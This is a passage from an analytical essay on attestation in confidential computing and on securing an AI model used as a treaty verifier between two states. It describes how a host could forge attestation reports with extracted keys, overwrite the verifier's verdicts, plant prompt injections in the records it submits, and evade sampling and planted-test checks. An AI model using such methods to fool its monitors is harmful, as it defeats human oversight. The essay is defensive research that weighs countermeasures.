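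But that defence works only if the VM's report is genuine. A thief with a stolen PCK can put anything in a forged report, including the hash of the rented server's TPM key. Going by the checks Flashbots lists for DCEA, such a forgery would seem to pass if the rented server had loaded the same software. The inspector would also have to check the chip's identifier. Sakurai notes that the developers of dstack have discussed combining the two checks.

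Unlike an ownership endorsement, DCEA can also cover the host's software. POE shows who owns a machine, but a dishonest administrator could still install a modified hypervisor on it. In the version of DCEA for customers who rent a whole server, the TPM's signing key works only if the host has started with the approved software. Rezabek and colleagues built their DCEA prototype with TDX on Google's cloud. DCEA doesn't yet support SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP lacks the registers in which a TDX virtual machine records what it loads after launch. Flashbots notes that most known attacks by malicious hypervisors have targeted SEV-SNP.

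TPMs are also slow. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one, compared with about 5 for TEE Anchor. The comparison is a little unfair, because the TPM figures are for producing evidence and the TEE Anchor figure is for checking it. A half-second delay could be a nuisance for a service that attests every new connection, but would matter little to an inspector who checks a server once a day.

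A TPM also gives attackers another target. Sakurai mentions TPM-Fail, an attack on TPMs that needs no physical access.

### Location from network timing

An owner's signature does not show where a machine is, and a stolen server can keep its endorsement. Network timing provides some independent evidence, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

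greatest distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a device at a known place gets an answer from a server in 0.79 milliseconds, the server must be within 79 kilometres of it. Measurements from several such devices each define a circle around the device, and the server must lie where all the circles overlap.

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay (2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*) used timing measurements to check the location of a rented server with a B200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The measurements came from 169 probes in RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. They discarded one probe because its time was impossibly short for its registered position. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

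The method's precision depends on having a probe nearby. For a server with an older V100 GPU, the closest usable probe was farther away, and the method could only place the machine within 270 kilometres of its claimed site. In another test, the researchers timed connections from the rented machine to fixed landmarks, and the smallest circle they could place it in had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The machine was supposed to be in Sofia, but the timings were also consistent with Reykjavik.

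Even a 44-kilometre radius covers about 6,000 square kilometres, which could include both the guarded data centre and a workshop where someone is attaching an interposer. Timing is better suited to showing which country a chip is in, and Alpay and Alpay mention proposals to require this of controlled AI chips.

The host can delay its answers but can't make them arrive sooner than the distance allows, so only a fast answer is evidence of location. It shows that something is near the probe, but that could be a relay answering for a GPU elsewhere. To prevent this, Alpay and Alpay combine the network timings with a fingerprint of the GPU, based on how long its processing units take to reach different parts of its memory. The fingerprint stayed stable for six hours under full load. It also perfectly separated two GPUs, but these were different models, and they rely on earlier work for telling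 apart two GPUs of the same model.

The fingerprint probably doesn't rule out a relay either. The probes time a connection to a network port, not the measurement of the GPU. One full measurement of the B200's memory takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 500,000 kilometres through fibre. A small computer at the claimed site could answer the probes while the GPU supplied the fingerprint from another continent. Alpay and Alpay present the method as a check on cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof.

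### Trusting the operator again

Except for network timing, these schemes depend on someone, usually the operator, keeping the machine safe. But TEEs were meant to remove the need to trust the operator. A reader of the Ritual engineer's review asked whether the conclusion was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?"

The engineer replied that he objected to trusting TEEs on machines in an attacker's hands, and that a cloud company's endorsement shows that the machine isn't. Flashbots similarly argues that anyone who uses a TEE in the cloud already relies on the cloud company not to attack the hardware, so an endorsement requires no new trust and makes clear which company the customer is relying on. The customer trusts that company to guard its machines and issue honest certificates, but doesn't have to let it read her data. The TEE is still meant to protect her from other customers,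 from intruders who take over the hypervisor and from administrators who can't reach the hardware.

This works well for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, because a thief with a compromised chip at home can no longer pretend to be that company. But the hospital still depends on the company to reset or disown every server that leaves the building, and Flashbots warns that a dishonest operator could sell endorsed machines without doing so. An endorsement also doesn't protect the hospital from the software attack on AMD's Milan processors.

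Tying a report to a known machine or owner doesn't rule out forgery when the operator is the suspect. Suppose an inspector wants to check a developer that runs the agreed verifier on its own server. The developer can truthfully endorse the server as its own, but the inspector already knew that. A list of declared chips helps a little more, because the developer can't use keys from a chip it bought elsewhere and must extract them from a chip on the list. But the developer has physical access to those chips. A useful endorsement would have to come from someone else who had kept the server out of the developer's reach from the beginning.

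## Could a forged report certify a modified AI verifier?

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to limit how they train AI models. Each wants to check the other's training records, but these include code, data and saved copies of models that neither would show to a rival's staff. The states therefore agree on one AI model to read both sets of records and sign verdicts of "compliant" or "violation". They fix its instructions and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A hosts the model in a confidential VM with a GPU, and B's inspector sees only the attestation reports and the verdicts. If A has extracted the server's attestation key, it can run a changed model and still give the inspector a report that passes every check.

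Researchers have proposed verifiers of this kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to examine models they would not let foreign staff handle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI auditors that could follow up on their findings, as human inspectors do, and then have their memory wiped. It adds that it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for this.

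### What attestation has to cover

The launch measurement identifies the software in the confidential VM, but the model's weights may arrive later. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs safety tests on an AI model inside a TEE. Including the weights in the enclave's starting image would have taken too much memory, so the enclave received them while it was running. The program inside hashed the weights, the test code and the test data, and the signed report linked these hashes to the result. The relying party therefore has to trust that the program hashes the files it actually uses. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured image contains the expected hashes of the model's files, so the measurement also determines which model the software should accept.

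Changing a model's instructions makes it a different verifier, even if its weights stay the same. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a design for a funding agency that scores applications with a language model. Each score comes with a signed record that links the original application, the cleaned-up text the model read, the model and its scoring instructions, the time and the result. A treaty verifier would need a similar record for each verdict.

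*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that also measures a model's tools and its adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. Without this check, A could add an adapter that makes the model overlook one type of training run, and the hash of the main weights would still match.

| Part | The inspector's evidence | How A could get around it |
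|---|---|---|
| Processor | A certificate chain ending at Intel or AMD | Use an extracted key to sign a report for a TEE that doesn't exist |
| GPU | Nvidia's report, which the confidential VM checks | Forge the VM's report, so that nothing checks the GPU, or relay another GPU's report |
| Software | The launch measurement | Replay the agreed measurement, or alter the program in memory after launch |
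| Weights, adapters and instructions | Hashes that the software contains or computes | Run doctored software that reports the agreed hashes and loads something else |
| Verdict key | A hash of the public key in the report | Generate the key outside the TEE, or read the genuine one from the memory bus |
| Records | A hash of the records in each signed verdict | Hash the full records but show the model only some of them |

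All the other evidence depends on the processor's report. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a design with an authenticated, encrypted channel between the confidential VM and the GPU. If the VM is genuine, this channel should prevent A from substituting another GPU. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure*, users leave the GPU check entirely to the attested service. That saves them work, but anyone who can forge the VM's report can then fake the GPU check too.

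*INTCC* (2026) adds evidence about what the program did after launch. The program hashes a log of its actions, puts the hash in the attestation report, and proves that the log complies with the agreed rules without revealing the log. The design relies on attestation to show that the log is genuine. With an extracted key, A could write a compliant log, produce a valid proof for it, and put its hash in a forged report.

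### How A could forge a verdict

A first extracts the server's key, either by reading it from the memory bus of an Intel server or by using BadFuse on an AMD Milan chip. B's inspector then sends a nonce. On an ordinary computer, A generates a key pair and writes a report containing the agreed measurement, the hashes of the agreed weights and instructions, acceptable firmware versions, and a hash that covers the inspector's nonce and A's public key. A signs the report with the extracted key, or with an attestation key that the extracted key certifies. If the inspector asks for separate evidence about the GPU, A forwards her nonce to a genuine confidential GPU elsewhere. The inspector now believes that A's public key belongs to the agreed verifier, and she will accept any verdict A signs with it.

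A could retrain the model or add a line to its instructions telling it to ignore a particular project. It would be simpler to run the agreed model on all the records and overwrite the one verdict that matters. This takes no skill in AI, and the verifier behaves correctly in every other case.

A could also read the genuine verifier's verdict key from the memory bus, as Chuang and colleagues did with signing keys in an AMD confidential VM. This would not require forging an attestation report.

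Even a perfect attestation report shows only that the agreed model read what A gave it, so A can still cheat without a stolen key. A wrote its own records, so it can hide instructions to the model in them, an attack called prompt injection. In Bicakci's design, software strips out hidden text and logs suspicious phrases before the model reads a document, but Bicakci accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A could also submit false records. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because testing the declared models and data doesn't mean much until an inspector has established that the state really carried out the training it declared.

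### Which steps researchers have demonstrated

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this forgery on Intel servers, where their unprotected language-model front end passed Nvidia's attestation. Shen and Qin obtained the root seed of AMD's Milan chips, and other teams made altered virtual machines on AMD hardware pass as the originals.

None of these teams attacked a verifier that issues verdicts, but overwriting a verdict takes only ordinary programming. We can also safely infer that A could put the hash of the agreed weights in a forged report, because whoever has the key chooses what the report contains.

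It is less certain that A could keep the deception secret for years. Extracting a key takes people, and one of them might talk. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes partly because they could expose attempts to get around the technical checks, but say that such programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. TEE.fail took only six researchers, so A might need to tell very few people about the forgery, although the forbidden training run itself would probably involve many more.

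### False verdicts, exposed records and denials

A forged report could lead to a false verdict in either direction. A could clear itself of a violation or accuse B of one. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is cheating. If a cheating A can always forge a "compliant" verdict, receiving one tells B nothing, and the chance remains 10 per cent. If A could do so only one time in twenty, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent:

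(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.006

The forgery could also expose B's data. B encrypts its records with the public key in the attestation report, and if A made that key outside a TEE, A can decrypt them. Baker and colleagues point out that declarations of this kind would contain an AI company's most valuable property, its model weights and algorithms. A might run the agreed model and issue only true verdicts while copying the records, so checking the verdicts would not reveal the theft. A could also read any confidential tests B supplied and prepare its own records to pass them.

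The third harm is repudiation, in which a party rejects a true verdict by claiming that someone stole the keys, even if no one did. If the verifier finds a violation in B's records, B can say that A forged the verdict on A's own server, and A can't prove that it didn't, because a stolen key leaves no trace in the report. A could also reject a verdict against itself by blaming a government with influence over the manufacturer, since Intel keeps copies of its root keys and AMD can recompute its chips' keys.

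Suppose other countries think there is a 10 per cent chance that B broke the agreement, and the genuine verifier never makes a mistake. They also think there is a 5 per cent chance that A would forge an accusation against an innocent B. After a verdict of "violation", the chance that B is guilty is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

The verdict would be conclusive if forgery were impossible, but the remaining 31 per cent could be enough for B's allies to refuse to impose sanctions.

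### What the proposals assume about physical attack

Designs for attested audits mostly accept the usual claims about TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues consider attackers with physical access, but say that isolation and memory encryption protect data in use from them. They also assume that nobody can extract the hardware's signing key. Their paper appeared a few months before WireTap and TEE.fail. Those attacks did not target Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which the prototype runs on, but the paper describes the design as compatible with TDX and SEV-SNP, and researchers have since extracted keys from servers of both kinds.

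Some later papers make similar assumptions. *zk-Agreements* (2025) uses a TEE to evaluate the terms of confidential agreements and excludes physical tampering from its threat model. Bicakci, writing six months after TEE.fail, claims protection from a dishonest hosting company only "under the standard TEE threat model", which, for Intel and AMD, excludes attacks on the memory bus.

Work on treaties assumes a stronger opponent. Scher and Thiergart consider the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on evading verification. They think existing chips are probably insecure against such states, and expect better ones to take at least two years to develop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, published their work. Its *Summary* (2026) still says that current chip security isn't designed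 to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key.

Baker and colleagues also consider the possibility that the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user all work together for one state. They expect security features in current AI chips to fail against such an opponent. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies, and chip companies rarely ask top outside experts to attack their products. Replacing four million insecure H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore treat chip security as one of six approaches, alongside separate monitoring devices, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

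*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that TEEs on AI chips still need research and development before governments can rely on them. It considers Nvidia's TEE the most relevant to AI governance because it is on the AI chip itself. The borrowed GPU report in TEE.fail weakens that argument, since the attackers never had to break the GPU. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several other verification methods that rely on attested answers from AI models, so a forged report could undermine those methods too. None of the four AI vendors it reviewed lets customers use Nvidia's confidential computing through their APIs.

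### Chips from several manufacturers

The states could run the verifier on three platforms from different manufacturers and accept a verdict only if all three agree. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step of an audit on several kinds of TEE, so each party can choose which attestation to believe. They warn that using several kinds makes the data less secure, because one broken TEE is enough to leak it.

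Suppose each platform has a 0.1 probability of being broken. If the breaks are independent, the probability that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose there is also a 0.05 probability of a common flaw that breaks all three at once. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The common flaw makes a unanimous forgery about 50 times as likely. It makes less difference to the danger of a leak, which is already high:

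| What A wants to do | Platforms it has to break | Probability with independent flaws | Probability with a common flaw as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a unanimous verdict | All three | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Forge a majority verdict | At least two | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Read B's records | At least one | 27.1% | 30.7% |

With a fourth platform, the probability of a unanimous forgery would fall to 0.01 per cent if the flaws were independent, but it would stay at about 5 per cent with the common flaw.

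The three platforms could realistically share a flaw. Chuang and colleagues exploited the deterministic memory encryption that both Intel and AMD servers use, although they obtained attestation keys only from Intel servers. All three platforms might also use Nvidia GPUs. If A hosts all three, it can also attack all three, and a state prepared to put an interposer in one server would be very unlikely to leave the other two alone. B should therefore not treat the breaks as independent.

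*AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system in which Intel and AMD TEEs attest to each other. This lets them work together but doesn't make them independent checks. If A forges a report for the Intel TEE, a genuine AMD TEE that relies on that report will trust A's doctored program.

### A copy hosted by each side

If B hosts a second copy of the verifier, A can forge verdicts from its own copy but not from B's. Each state would first publish a hash of its records so both copies could check that they were reading the same records. If both copies then cleared A, B would have good reason to believe the verdict. If both found a violation, A could hardly blame B's server alone.

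If the copies disagreed, one side might be cheating, but the disagreement could also come from hardware differences, because small rounding differences add up and can make the same model give slightly different answers on different hardware. Baker and colleagues list this as a problem that verification would have to control. The states would need to agree in advance on how to handle borderline cases.

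The larger drawback is the risk to confidentiality. A's records would now be on a server in B's possession, and B could attach an interposer to it as easily as A could to its own. A second copy therefore protects the states from false verdicts but gives each a chance to steal the other's secrets. They might accept that risk for summaries of training runs but probably not for model weights.

### Repeated runs and planted cases

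Scher and Thiergart, and also Baker and colleagues, discuss rerunning a random sample of a state's declared AI work on computers that both sides trust. The inspector could check verdicts the same way. Suppose A's server has issued 1,000 verdicts and she reruns 50, chosen at random after A has committed to the verdicts and the records. If one verdict is false, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If ten are false, her chance of finding at least one is about 40 per cent.

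She would do better to repeat all 1,000. An AI verifier probably needs far less computing power than the training runs it inspects, so this might be feasible. But then the trusted computers would do all the work, and the states would no longer need A's server.

The inspector could also plant records whose correct verdicts she already knows. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest party might recognise such tests, though they expect this to be difficult. Here it could be easy, because A knows which records it wrote and can infer that any others submitted as A's are tests. Even if A didn't recognise a test, it could pass by running the agreed model on every record and changing only the verdict on its forbidden run. Planted records are still useful for catching an outdated model or a crude substitute.

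Neither method would reveal that A was copying B's records.

### A server that neither side controls alone

The states could instead put the verifier where neither can tamper with it alone, such as in the small "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues describe. The inspecting side supplies the chips and guards them against tampering, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, including storage devices and radio signals. Since A and B inspect each other, both would need guards at the hardware and at the exits. A third country could run the site, although Baker and colleagues expect third parties to take longer to set up and to lack the intelligence services of a major state.

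The states have to start guarding the server before it arrives, since someone could extract a chip's root seed at the factory or in transit. They could reduce this risk by jointly picking a few servers at random from a large shipment, sealing them in tamper-evident enclosures, and watching them with cameras. They would also have to keep the server off outside networks, because a software attack such as BadFuse doesn't require physical access.

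With both sides present, the verifier depends less on the manufacturer's keys. Officials from A and B can load the software together and compare its hash with the agreed one. The attestation report becomes a second check, useful against mistakes and against an intruder who changes the software without access to the keys. This arrangement needs no new chips. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet. However, A has to let foreign officials into a building on its territory or send its most sensitive records abroad.

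Joint control also makes a true verdict harder to reject. An official from each state could countersign every verdict as the server issues it, so a state that later claimed a verdict was forged with a stolen key would have to explain why its own official had signed it. If a dispute still arose, the states could run the agreed model again on newly chosen hardware, using the published hashes to confirm that the records were the same. A theft of the first server's keys would not affect the new verdict.
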